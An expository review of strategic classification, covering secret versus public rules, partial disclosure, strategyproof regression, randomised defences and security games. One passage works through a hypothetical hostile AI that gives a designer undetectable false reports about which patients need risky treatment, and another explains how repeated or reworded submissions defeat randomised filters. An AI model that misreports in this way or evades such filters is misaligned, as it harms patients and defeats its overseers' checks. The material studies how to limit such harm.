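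Prosper's records of friendships between users showed who would be most likely to misjudge the rule. Because all but one of her contacts had been refused, one borrower misjudged the rule, changed her details and lost a loan she would otherwise have got. Secrecy therefore puts people with few or unrepresentative contacts at a disadvantage, whether or not there is a duty to explain decisions.

These experiments used real loan data, but the borrowers' responses were simulated, and the labels were Prosper's own credit grades, not records of who repaid. A more basic limitation is that the hidden classifier was designed for people who know it. Such a classifier has a high threshold that qualified people are expected to meet, which they can't do reliably if they don't know what it is. A firm that could predict people's guesses would choose a different rule, and the paper notes that a hidden rule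 can sometimes have a lower error rate than the best public one. Its evidence is therefore strongest against firms that raise the threshold and also hide it.

### Telling people part of the rule

A decision-maker can also disclose part of a rule. A technology company might tell candidates that its interviews will cover lists and binary trees without revealing the questions. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) study announcements that name several possible classifiers, which must include the real one. People begin with shared beliefs about which classifier is in use, rule out any that the announcement omits, and decide whether to change their features.

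In one of their examples, with the scores multiplied by ten, half the applicants score 0 and half score 4. Anyone with a score of at least 3 is qualified, and each extra point costs a tenth of what acceptance is worth. The cutoff is 5, but applicants assign probability 0.2 to a cutoff of 1, 0.1 to 5 and 0.7 to 7.

| Announcement | Applicants at 0 | Applicants at 4 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
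| "The cutoff is 5" | Move to 5 and get in | Move to 5 and get in | 50% |
| None | Move to 7 and get in | Move to 7 and get in | 50% |
| "The cutoff is 1 or 5" | Move to 1 and fail | Move to 5 and get in | 100% |

After the third announcement, applicants believe the cutoff is 1 with probability 2/3. For an unqualified applicant, moving to 1 is worth $2/3 - 0.1 \approx 0.57$, while moving to 5 is worth only $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. A qualified applicant needs just one more point to be certain of getting in, so she moves up by one.

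The announcement is true, but it works only because applicants are mistaken about which cutoff is more likely. An unqualified applicant aims for 1 only if she thinks the probability of that cutoff is above 0.6. If the college used the same announcement every year, applicants would notice that nobody got in with a 1, and the unqualified ones would start aiming for 5. This kind of partial disclosure can therefore stop working over time in the same way as complete secrecy.

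In another example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, people with scores of at least 1.9 are qualified, and moving a distance $d$ costs $d$. The best public cutoff is 2, which classifies only 55 per cent of people correctly because everyone above 1 moves up to it. If people instead believe that the cutoff is 1.8 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, unqualified people go no further than 1.8, and an actual cutoff of 2 makes no mistakes. Cohen and colleagues present this as a gain from partial disclosure, but they announce only that the cutoff is 1.8 or 2, which people already believed. People learn nothing from the announcement, so the example supports disclosing nothing rather than disclosing part of the rule.

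What the decision-maker should disclose also depends on which mistakes matter more. Cohen and colleagues prove that, when the cutoff is at or above the true standard, no other announcement leads to fewer wrongful rejections of qualified people than full disclosure. If the decision-maker says nothing, it accepts at most as many unqualified people as it would under full disclosure. A university worried about missing good students therefore has a reason to publish its cutoff, while a lender worried about defaults may prefer to say nothing or to name a well-chosen set of possible cutoffs.

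### Changing a rule that people learn from the past

Many institutions keep their current rule secret but let people see the old ones, as universities do when they publish last year's cutoffs. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models a decision-maker who judges people one at a time and can change the classifier after each decision. People respond to a weighted average of past classifiers, where each classifier has $\gamma$ times the weight of the one that came after it. When $\gamma$ is near 0, people give the latest classifier almost all the weight, and when it is near 1, they weight all past classifiers almost equally.

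They find that secrecy can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, or by $k_{\text{in}}$, the largest number of different starting profiles that people can turn into the same final one. The first factor, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$, reflects how slowly people update their beliefs about the rule when it changes. The second arises because people with outdated beliefs may alter their features even when this can't get them accepted. The decision-maker sees only the altered profile, which could have come from any of up to $k_{\text{in}}$ originals, so it learns less from each mistake about how to improve the rule.

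These are worst-case results, and the two factors don't have to apply at once. They concern decision-makers who don't randomise and are still looking for a good rule. Shao and colleagues assume that some classifier makes no mistakes once people respond to it. A decision-maker who used that classifier throughout would make no mistakes, even without announcing it. In this model, secrecy is harmful because the rule changes while people are still responding to older versions. If the rule never changed, anyone who knew an old version would know the current one.

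### Hiding what an adversary needs to know

A system can also publish its rule but withhold a fact that people would need to exploit it. In *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (Zhang, Parasnis and Amin, 2026), a planner sets public prices, such as research subsidies, for a network of firms. The planner has to ask the firms for private information to choose the prices well, but a firm may lie to push the prices in its favour.

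A firm's gain from the policy depends on its own costs and on how much it benefits from its neighbours' work, so higher costs can go with either a larger or a smaller gain. Zhang and colleagues show that the direction depends on how much of the firm's position in the network comes from itself rather than from others. If 70 per cent comes from others, a 1 per cent rise in the firm's cost of an activity raises its benefit from that activity by about 0.4 per cent. If only 30 per cent comes from others, the same rise lowers the benefit by about 0.4 per cent. A firm that doesn't know the network can't tell which case it is in, or whether overstating or understating its costs would benefit it. The planner withholds information about the network to encourage honest reports.

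The design draws on research into ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid choices whose odds are unknown. In a standard model, people judge each choice by the worst odds they consider possible. Suppose a firm would gain 1 from a false report in one kind of network and lose 1 in the other. If it considers any odds possible, it treats lying as a loss of 1 and tells the truth. But if it guesses that the favourable network has a 60 per cent chance, it expects to gain 0.2 by lying, so it lies.

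Knowing the planner's method doesn't help a firm that knows nothing about the network. But firms usually know who their own collaborators are, and in a small industry they could put together most of the network by sharing that information.

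## Keeping the rule public and fixed

A secret rule stops working once people learn it, and randomising a rule means sometimes taking a worse action. A designer can avoid both problems with a rule that always treats the same facts the same way and still works when everyone knows it. To find one, the designer has to predict how people will respond to it.

### Raising the cutoff

On the test scored from 1 to 100, the true standard is 50 and each added point costs a third of what a place is worth. With a public cutoff of 52, the college makes no mistakes. It can find this cutoff by taking 49, the highest unqualified score, and adding three points, which together cost as much as a place is worth. If each point costs a share $k$ of that value, the cutoff is $49 + 1/k$.

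Only the qualified applicants at 50 and 51 pay for the higher cutoff, because they have to buy points. A college that cares only about accuracy therefore has no reason to avoid this waste.

Hardt and colleagues, in *Strategic Classification*, extend the method to people with many features. Their main result covers separable costs, where each profile $x$ has a price $g(x)$ and moving from $x$ to $y$ costs

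$$\max\{0,\; g(y) - g(x)\}.$$

Suppose a school looks at test scores and the number of books in a family's home. If two profiles have the same price, a family that can afford one can afford the other. Accepting only one achieves nothing, because families would switch to it. The school can therefore accept every profile $x$ whose price $g(x)$ is at least some threshold $t$. If acceptance is worth 1, families who started with $g(x) > t - 1$ get in, and the school only needs to find the $t$ that makes the fewest mistakes on past examples.

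The best rule of this kind may still be a poor one. If books are free, people can add them to their profiles without spending more, so the rule must leave them out, however well they once predicted success at school. When costs aren't separable, finding even a near-optimal rule is NP-hard.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer who removes a link to malware is harder to detect but loses revenue, so the researchers treated the lost revenue as the manipulation cost. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the cost estimates were quite inaccurate and spammers gamed it only a little.

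*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) used spam data to measure how much gaming reduces accuracy. A classifier that ignored gaming was right 81 per cent of the time when nobody gamed it, but only about 54 per cent when people did, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A classifier trained with the correct costs of gaming recovered to about 80 per cent over most of the range tested. This is a best case, because a real designer has to estimate those costs.

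### When no cutoff works

Braverman and Garg identify several situations in which no cutoff can restore the accuracy that gaming destroys. If an applicant can move from 49 to 50 for nothing, no fixed rule can tell the two scores apart. Cutoffs also fail when the scale ends too soon. On a scale that ends at 100, an applicant at 49 can buy at most 51 points. If each point costs less than 1/51 of the value of a place, it is worth her while to reach 100, and every cutoff that admits anyone admits her. In their two-feature example, the scale ends immediately above the standard, and every fixed rule is right only half the time.

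The cost of raising a score can also jump. Suppose cheap coaching can raise anyone's score to 60, but no amount of money can raise it further. A cutoff of 60 or below lets in unqualified applicants who have had coaching, while a cutoff of 61 shuts out qualified applicants who score between 50 and 60.

Cutoffs also fail when some people can raise their scores more easily than others. Suppose there are two applicants at each score, and one needs a third of a unit of effort to gain a point while the other needs a tenth. A cutoff of 52 classifies the higher-effort group correctly but admits seven unqualified applicants from the lower-effort group. Raising it to 59 classifies the lower-effort group correctly but rejects seven qualified applicants from the higher-effort group. Every cutoff in between also produces seven errors, and any other cutoff produces more.

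If one group is larger, the college makes the fewest mistakes by choosing the cutoff that suits that group, so it misjudges only applicants from the smaller one. Braverman and Garg similarly prove that, for a wide range of costs, the best fixed rule classifies the minority less accurately than the majority, whether the minority's costs are higher or lower.

Randomising does better in this example. Suppose the college accepts 5 per cent of applicants who score 45, 15 per cent of those who score 46, and so on up to 95 per cent at 54. It rejects everyone below 45 and accepts everyone above 54. An extra point then never raises the chance of acceptance by more than 10 percentage points, so nobody in either group gains by buying one. The college makes five mistakes on average instead of seven, and they fall equally on the two groups.

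### Giving manipulable data less weight

Many decisions set an amount, such as the size of a loan or a website's place in search results. A designer can discourage gaming of these decisions by making the amount depend less on data that people can manipulate. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works out how much to reduce that dependence.

Their designer wants to match an amount to a person's true quality $\eta$, but sees only a measure $x$ that people can inflate. The designer announces the rule $Y = \beta x + \beta_0$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the measure. People respond by inflating it in proportion to that weight and to their own gaming ability $\gamma$:

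$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma,$$

where $m$ reflects how easy the measure is to manipulate. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the designer could subtract the inflation and lose nothing. But people differ, so a high $x$ can mean high quality or skilful gaming.

Suppose that $m = 1$, that quality and gaming ability each have a variance of 1, and that they are unrelated. With the best choice of $\beta_0$, the average squared error is

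$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4 .$$

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences in quality. The second is the error from gaming, which rises steeply with the weight because people game more and their gaming affects the decision more.

| Weight $\beta$ | How the designer arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the data | 1 |
| 1 | Uses data from before anyone gamed the rule | 1 |
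| 0.68 | Keeps re-estimating until the weight stops changing | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Chooses the best weight in advance and keeps to it | 0.29 |

A naive designer, who uses a weight of 1, does no better than one who ignores the data. Re-estimating the weight as people respond removes most of the error. Because a weight of 0.68 is exactly right for the data it produces, lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit. Lowering it also reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative, so the best weight is below 0.68.

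This rule works only if the designer commits to it. Once the designer has announced a weight of 0.59, people game less, and the best weight for the resulting data is 0.74. If people expect the designer to raise the weight, they will game more. Competition makes it hard to keep the weight low. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to its rivals, so a market with many banks tends towards the weight of 0.68.

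The best weight can be above 1. If sellers with poor products buy more fake reviews, gaming narrows the apparent gap between good and bad sellers, and when gaming is mild, the designer may need the higher weight to restore it. Even then, the best weight is lower than the one the designer would reach by re-estimating. This may not hold if the designer also values gaming ability, as a college might if students who prepare well for tests also do well in their courses.

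The economists Darrell Duffie and Piotr Dworczak study a similar tradeoff, between noise and manipulation, in a financial benchmark. Suppose a benchmark is a weighted average of two prices for the same asset. The first comes from one large trade and has an error variance of 1, while the second comes from scattered small trades and has an error variance of 4. Without manipulation, the benchmark is most accurate with a weight of 0.8 on the large trade. But suppose the trader behind it also holds contracts that pay according to the benchmark, and shifts his price up or down by an amount equal to the weight. If the weight is $w$, the expected squared error is

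$$w^2 + 4(1-w)^2 + w^4,$$

and the best weight falls to about 0.68. The error from noise rises from 0.80 to 0.88, while the error from manipulation falls from 0.41 to 0.21.

A designer can also limit how many decisions a source can affect. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) applies this to an AI system that may not share its designer's aims. The designer chooses which facts about patients to give the AI, and the AI reports how those facts relate to the need for a risky treatment. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it and −1 for treating one who doesn't.

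Suppose the designer knows that 40 per cent of patients need treatment, and gives the AI a fact that divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. An AI that shares the designer's aims might reveal that the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, for a payoff of 0.4. A hostile AI could claim that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. That matches the known total, so the designer can't detect the lie. If nobody in the larger group needs treatment, the payoff is −0.6.

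Now suppose that 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the AI can only distinguish 1 per cent of patients from the other 99 per cent. The AI can't claim that most of the larger group need treatment, because the designer knows the total is too low. It can therefore cause at most 1 per cent of patients to be mistreated, and can help at most 1 per cent. When the designer already knows that few patients in a group need treatment, each increase in the AI's influence improves the best case and worsens the worst case at a constant rate. A designer who cares about a weighted average of the two cases will therefore choose full trust or none, but one with a fixed limit on acceptable harm may choose partial trust.

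### A field experiment in Kenya

A designer needs to know what manipulation costs to give manipulable data the right weight. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) estimates these costs for several kinds of behaviour and builds them into an ordinary regression. If $x_i$ is what person $i$ would do without incentives and $C_i$ is a matrix of that person's manipulation costs, a rule with weights $\beta$ changes the behaviour to $x_i + C_i^{-1}\beta$. The method chooses the weights that best predict the outcome from this changed behaviour.

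A simulation with three kinds of behaviour compares this approach with ordinary regression and with the common practice of re-estimating a rule after people have gamed it.

| Rule | Squared error if nobody games | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Re-estimated once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Re-estimated 100 times | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Robust rule, correct costs | 9.2 | 1.9 |
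| Robust rule, wrong costs | 6.9 | 10.8 |

The robust rule has much lower decision quality than ordinary regression because it subtracts expected gaming, but it nearly eliminates the exploitation loss. Ordinary regression puts a weight of about 3 on one easily manipulated behaviour, while the robust rule puts 0.5 on it and relies more on another. Repeated re-estimation reaches almost the same result, but only after many rounds of bad decisions. In the last row, the designer uses costs twice as high as the true ones and ignores the links between behaviours, which makes the error more than five times as large.

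The field experiment involved 1,557 adults in Nairobi who owned smartphones. Björkegren and colleagues modelled it on lending apps that use phone records to judge borrowers. Regulations prevented them from making real loans, so their app paid cash rewards through weekly challenges. They preregistered the design with the AEA RCT Registry.

In some weeks, participants had no incentive to change their behaviour, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. Their responses showed that outgoing communications were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts easier than calls. Complicated measures, such as the variability of call lengths, were harder to change than simple averages. To imitate what people might learn over time, the researchers used focus groups to find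 the best ways of gaming each behaviour and discussed these methods with every participant.

In the main challenges, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some challenges used a standard rule and others a robust one, and the researchers varied how much they told participants about the rule. Disclosure reduced the predictive performance of standard rules by 23 per cent on average, and that of robust rules by about 8 per cent. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, replacing a secret rule with a public one would reduce performance by less than 8 per cent.

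This is stronger evidence than the simulations, because real people had money at stake and chose their own responses. But some of the rules predicted very little even before anyone gamed them. The simple rules chosen for the challenges explained about 62 per cent of the variation in overall phone activity, but less than 2 per cent of the variation in income and less than 0.5 per cent in intelligence test scores. A lender would also have more to lose than the researchers did, and its borrowers would stand to gain more than 1,000 shillings. These figures come from the April 2020 version of the study, now titled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026). The current version has an online appendix dated August 2026, so the results may have changed.

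### Rules under which honesty is always best

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can do better by lying, whatever the others report. People then have no reason to study the rule or guess what others will report. But a rule that ignores every report is also strategyproof, so the property is valuable only if the decisions are good too.

Suppose three people who share an office want it at 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and each wants the thermostat as close as possible to their own preference. If they set it to the average of their requests, honest answers give 21 degrees, but the person who wants 25 can get it by asking for 37. If they use the median instead, the thermostat goes to 20. Asking for 37 then changes nothing, and asking for less than 20 only makes the room colder.

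The median is slightly less accurate than the average. The sum of the squared differences from what people want is 29 at the median of 20 degrees, compared with 26 at the average. The gap is larger in the worst case. If 51 people want 0 and 49 want 1, the median is 0 and its squared error is nearly twice that of the average.

*Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extends this to predictions that depend on public facts about each person. People with a stake in a forecast do distort it. The paper cites managers of Zara clothing shops, who inflated their stock requests when popular items were scarce. In the paper's model, each person reports one private number and wants the prediction for them to be close to the truth. People can manipulate least squares, the standard method, by exaggerating their reports, just as they can with an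 average.

The fixed rule minimises a weighted sum of absolute errors. As with the median, someone whose report is already above the fitted line can't move the line by raising it further. The weights depend only on public facts, so nobody can change them by lying. With $d$ coefficients to estimate, the squared error is at most $d+1$ times the least-squares minimum, and no strategyproof fixed rule can guarantee better. The best previous guarantee grew with the number of people. For a straight line, which has two coefficients, fitted to 1,000 reports, the guaranteed factor falls from 1,000 to 3.

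Huang and colleagues also study random rules under which lying never reduces a person's expected loss, to see whether randomising can reduce this extra error. One such rule draws a few people at random, fits their reports exactly, and then fits everyone else by least squares as closely as those exact fits allow. The people drawn have no reason to lie because their reports are already fitted exactly, and everyone else has limited influence. The table gives the best guarantees, as multiples of the least-squares error.

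| Coefficients | Fixed rule | Randomised, if people mind the size of the error | Randomised, if people mind its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.83 | 11 |

Randomising improves the guarantee a great deal if an error twice as large bothers people twice as much, but not at all if it bothers them four times as much. The designer therefore has to know how strongly people react to larger errors before deciding whether to randomise, whereas the fixed rule works in either case. But all these rules depend on people wanting an accurate prediction. A borrower who always wants a larger loan has a reason to lie under any rule that gives larger loans for higher reported numbers.

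A strategyproof fixed rule is harder to find for voting. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, restates a theorem that Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. Under this theorem, every strategyproof fixed rule for three or more options either always follows one particular voter's preferences or makes some option impossible to choose. The median avoids this because the options lie along a line and each voter always prefers outcomes closer to their favorite.

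Picking a voter at random and following that voter's first choice is the only randomised rule that resists lying for all preferences, treats voters equally and respects unanimous choices. If 99 of 100 voters want the same option, this rule still rejects it one time in a hundred. Lederer shows that a rule can avoid using chance when nearly everyone agrees, but only if voters like their favourite much more than their second choice. Otherwise, some of them gain by lying.

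### Deterring people by being predictable

A predictable response can prevent manipulation, because people can't avoid a penalty if they don't know what triggers it. Sandeep Baliga, an economist at Northwestern University, makes this argument about national security in Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?* (2017). He rejects Richard Nixon's "madman theory", which holds that adversaries act more cautiously when they fear an impulsive president.

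Baliga compares deterrence to paying an employee. If pay is random and doesn't depend on the work, the employee has no reason to work. In the same way, suppose an opponent gains $T$ by provoking a country and loses $D$ if it retaliates. If the country attacks with probability $a$ after a provocation and $b$ without one, the opponent has a reason to hold back only when

$$(a-b)D \ge T .$$

If a leader is equally likely to attack in either case, $a$ equals $b$ and the opponent gains nothing from restraint. Baliga warns that North Korea might act more recklessly if it couldn't tell how the United States would respond to aggression or to concessions. North Korea's leaders had also noticed that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after Libya gave up its nuclear programme.

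The formula doesn't require retaliation to be certain. Schelling's threats that leave something to chance can satisfy it, as long as opponents know that a provocation raises the risk. Baliga's argument therefore applies only to randomness that doesn't depend on what the opponent does. He also gives a case in which predictable retaliation would backfire. On his account, Al Qaeda wanted to provoke the United States into a larger war to win support. Such an opponent gains from retaliation, so it can easily manipulate a country that always retaliates.

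Baliga himself says that unpredictability can help in zero-sum games such as poker, and the two-store example is one. Now suppose the thief has to pay a fine of 2 whenever the robot catches him. If the robot always guards A, the thief robs B every night, takes 1 and never pays the fine. If the robot guards A with probability 0.65, the thief expects to lose 0.25 by attacking A and 0.05 by attacking B, so he stays at home and the owner loses nothing. The thief has to know that he will be fined if caught, but not where the robot will be.

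## What the adversary can observe and how often it can try

A random rule protects a system only if the adversary has to act before knowing the draw and can't try again. The thief who stayed at home had to choose before he knew where the robot was, and he had only one chance a night. If he could look through the window of store A first, or come back after finding the robot there, the owner's odds would no longer deter him.

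Theoretical results on strategic classification seem to conflict about what the adversary should be allowed to observe. In models with a single round, concealing the random draw from the adversary helps the system, but in models where the system learns over many rounds, concealing it can do the system serious harm.

### One round: conceal the draw

In the two-feature example, where faking costs 0.5, the Jury reached 75 per cent accuracy by accepting every 2 and half of the 1s. It could do this by tossing a coin for each person to choose between two classifiers, "accept everyone" and "accept only 2s". But if it announces the result before the person decides whether to fake, every unqualified person will fake when the result is "accept only 2s". Everyone is then accepted under either classifier, and accuracy drops to 50 per cent.

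Similarly, in any model with one round and a fixed population, people who know which classifier was drawn respond to it as if it were the only one. The random rule's accuracy is then an average of its classifiers' accuracies, so it can't exceed that of the best one. Geary and Gouk avoid this by concealing the draw.

### Many rounds: reveal it to the applicant

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) studies a learner that judges $T$ people one at a time and can change its rule after each. An adversary chooses who comes next, and that person changes her features if this helps her. The learner sees only the changed features and, afterwards, whether she was qualified.

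They judge the learner by its regret. Let $h_t$ be the classifier in round $t$, $u_t$ the person's true features, and $y_t$ her true label. Let $\mathrm{BR}_h(u)$ be the features that someone with true features $u$ shows in response to $h$, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(h_t, \mathrm{BR}_{h_t}(u_t), y_t\big) \;-\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(h, \mathrm{BR}_{h}(u_t), y_t\big).$$

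Regret is the learner's number of mistakes minus the number that the best single classifier in a given set $\mathcal{H}$ would have made on the same people if they had responded to that classifier. The number of extra mistakes per person shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of people, $T$, but not if it grows in proportion to $T$.

The main proofs use an arrangement of profiles that can be pictured as a lending problem. A lender sees either a plain credit profile or one of ten variations, each with a different type of account added. An applicant can, for free, add one account to a plain profile or close the added account on a variation. Each of the lender's ten classifiers accepts exactly one variation.

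Suppose the lender picks a classifier at random, with equal odds, and conceals its choice. A qualified applicant with a plain profile has to guess which account to open, and the lender wrongly rejects her nine times in ten. If the lender reveals its choice, she opens the right account and is accepted. The adversary still has to send each applicant before the draw, so if it sends an unqualified applicant who has one of the variations, the lender's draw matches that variation only one time in ten.

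A lender that conceals its draw is wrong at least half the time, whatever odds it uses. If it accepts plain profiles at least half the time, the adversary sends an unqualified applicant who can switch to one. If it accepts some variation at least half the time, the adversary sends an unqualified applicant who already has it. If it accepts no profile that often, the adversary sends a qualified applicant with a plain profile. The best of the ten fixed classifiers is wrong at most a tenth of the time, because at most one of them makes a mistake in each round.

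| Who knows the draw before acting | Extra mistakes per 1,000 applicants, in the worst case |
|---|---|
| The adversary and the applicant | At least 900 |
| Neither | At least 400 |
| Only the applicant | Falls towards 0 as the number of applicants grows |

The lender can still make many errors when manipulation is unprofitable. Suppose each change costs slightly more than half of what a loan is worth. The lender could accept plain profiles with probability 0.75 and variations with probability 0.25, and no applicant would gain by changing their profile. But the adversary can send qualified applicants with plain profiles or unqualified ones with variations, and the lender is wrong a quarter of the time in both cases. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that no choice of concealed probabilities gives a lower error rate against their adversary, and they present this as a limitation of the kind of rule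 that Braverman and Garg recommend.

A lender that reveals which classifier it has drawn still has to learn which classifiers are good, and this is hard because applicants' changes hide their true profiles. Ahmadi and colleagues have the lender accept everyone at a few randomly chosen times. Applicants then have no reason to change anything, so the lender can work out how each classifier would have done on their real profiles. Ignoring logarithms, regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$ if the adversary fixes the whole sequence of applicants in advance, and no faster than $T^{3/4}$ if the adversary reacts to the lender's choices.

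The two sets of results are compatible because the online model has two strategic parties, the one that chooses who applies and the applicant. Concealing the draw from the party that chooses who applies always helps the lender. Concealing it from the applicant stops unqualified people from faking, but also stops qualified people from making the changes that would get them accepted. In the two-feature example, nobody chooses who applies, and qualified people already have the feature they need, so concealment only stops the faking.

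The two literatures also measure success differently, and a learner with low regret can still be inaccurate. Every fixed rule in the two-feature example is right half the time. Over 1,000 people, half of them qualified, a Jury that reveals its coin tosses makes 500 mistakes and has zero regret, while one that conceals them makes 250 mistakes and has a regret of −250. A college should therefore start revealing its draws if it has evidence that someone is choosing who applies, or that qualified applicants fail because they don't know what to show. A theorem about hostile sequences isn't a reason to do so when the stream of applicants is ordinary.

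### The limits of revealed draws

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) tightens these bounds for learners that reveal their draws. With $n$ classifiers, none of which need be perfect, such a learner can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T \log n}$ over $T$ applicants, which is also the best possible rate when nobody manipulates. If the number of applicants grows a hundredfold, this bound grows tenfold, while a bound of $T^{3/4}$ grows about 32-fold.

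The improvement is possible because nobody changes her features to be rejected, so whenever the lender rejects someone, it knows it has seen her true profile. It can therefore learn from ordinary rejections, and less often needs to accept applicants regardless of their features. With ten classifiers and 10,000 applicants, it does this for about 1.5 per cent of applicants.

Randomising has less to offer when some classifier in the set is perfect. Let $d$ be the Littlestone dimension of the set, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when nobody manipulates. Let $\Delta$ be the largest number of other profiles that anyone can reach from a single profile. Earlier work had shown that, in the worst case, a deterministic learner makes a number of mistakes of order $d\Delta$. Hutton and colleagues proved that every learner, randomised or not,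 can face at least the order of

$$\min\{\sqrt{Td},\; d\Delta\}$$

mistakes. The two terms are equal at $T = d\Delta^2$. With more applicants than that, randomising can't improve on the deterministic lower bound. With fewer, it can, and they give an algorithm that makes at most the order of $\sqrt{Td\log\Delta}$ mistakes. For $d = 1$ and $\Delta = 100$, the boundary is at 10,000 applicants. With only 400, the bound for all learners is about 20 mistakes, compared with 100 for deterministic ones, if we ignore constant factors.

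The proof uses $n$ kinds of unqualified applicant and $n$ classifiers, each of which accepts a single profile. Each kind of applicant can reach all but one of those profiles. The adversary secretly picks one kind and keeps sending it, so the lender errs until it finds the one classifier that this kind can't satisfy. After each mistake, the lender sees only the profile that the applicant moved to, which $n-1$ kinds could have reached, so it rules out only the classifier it has just used. With 100 classifiers and at least 50 applicants, a lender that draws only from these classifiers expects at least 25 mistakes. The lender could identify the chosen kind by accepting everyone, but the adversary knows how likely it is to do this. When that probability is too high, the adversary sends a different unqualified applicant, who reveals nothing about the chosen kind.

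These bounds are for the worst arrangement of profiles. Randomising does much better in some other arrangements, including the one with ten types of account. Both papers assume that the learner knows which changes are possible, and neither allows a rejected applicant to reapply.

### Trying again

If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.05$, it rises quickly:

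| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

To keep the chance of at least one success in 20 tries down to 5 per cent, the defender would have to cut the chance of success per try, $p$, to about 0.26 per cent. An adversary who gains $v$ from a success and spends $k$ on each try has a reason to continue as long as $pv > k$, however often it has already failed.

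Randomising can therefore make a defence weaker. A deterministic filter that blocks a message will block it every time, but if a random filter lets the same message through 5 per cent of the time, a sender who submits it 20 times will probably succeed. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that machine-learning defences should avoid randomness where possible if attackers know how the defences work. It also reports that deterministic defences are easier to evaluate, and that removing the randomness doesn't weaken a defence that is truly robust. Randomness makes evaluation harder because a tester needs 59 tries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an attack that works 5 per cent of the time.

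In the two-feature example, suppose rejected applicants can apply once more for free. An unqualified person who keeps her 1 now gets in with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5. The Jury is still right about every qualified person but only a quarter of the others, so its accuracy falls from 75 to 62.5 per cent. With $k$ tries, its accuracy is $(1 + 0.5^k)/2$, which approaches the 50 per cent of a fixed rule as $k$ grows.

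The Jury can't fix this by lowering the odds of acceptance on each try. Suppose it accepts 1s with probability 0.29, so that two tries give about a 0.5 chance. After one rejection, an unqualified person who keeps her 1 has a 0.29 chance of a place worth 1. If she pays 0.5 to fake a 2, she is sure of the place and gains 0.5 overall. She therefore fakes, everyone gets in, and accuracy drops to 50 per cent. Charging 0.5 for a second application works better. It removes the gain from trying again, and qualified people never pay it because they get in the first time.

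### Fixing the draw for each case

A designer can also make one draw for each case and reuse it. For example, a program can calculate the draw from a secret key and the text of a message, so the same message always gets the same result and sending it 20 times works no better than sending it once.

But the rule is now deterministic and only the key is secret, so people can learn the rule by varying the case. A sender who rewords the message 20 times gets 20 different draws and is back to a 64 per cent chance. The draw should therefore depend on something hard to change, such as a verified identity, rather than on the wording.

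Fixing the coin toss for each person protects the Jury only if people can't change their features between tries. Suppose an unqualified person in the two-feature example applies with her 1 and is rejected. She now knows that her classifier is "accept only 2s", so she fakes a 2 at a cost of 0.5 and applies again, certain of a place. Everyone gets in, and accuracy is 50 per cent, which is worse than the 62.5 per cent with fresh draws.

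Fixed draws also let an adversary reuse a success. With fresh draws and a 5 per cent chance per try, 100 successes take about 2,000 tries. With fixed draws, the adversary needs about 20 rewordings to find one that works and can then send it another 99 times, for a total of about 119 tries. Changing the key regularly limits reuse, but each change gives previously blocked messages another chance.

### Seeing one place and inferring another

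An adversary who sees part of a random draw may be able to infer the rest. Suppose two robots guard four equally valuable stores, A, B, C and D, and each store should have a robot half the time. The owner could toss a coin to decide whether to guard A and B or C and D. Each store would then be guarded half the time, but a thief who lives opposite A could tell from his window where both robots are, so he could always find an unguarded store.

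If the owner instead picks one of the six possible pairs with equal odds, each store still has a robot half the time. When the thief sees a robot at A, each of the other stores has one with probability 1/3. When he sees none at A, that probability is 2/3. If he robs one of the other stores every night, he succeeds half the time, the same as if he had seen nothing. If he can wait for nights when A has a robot, he succeeds two times in three.

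*Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from wildlife protection, where some poachers reportedly watch rangers before planning a hunt. Two rangers patrol four areas in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. A mixture of three patrol schedules covers every area with the intended probability at each time. But only one schedule covers the top-left area in the morning, and it leaves two specific areas empty in the afternoon. The other two schedules leave the bottom-left area empty in the afternoon. A poacher who checks the top-left area in the morning can therefore always identify an area that will be empty in the afternoon.

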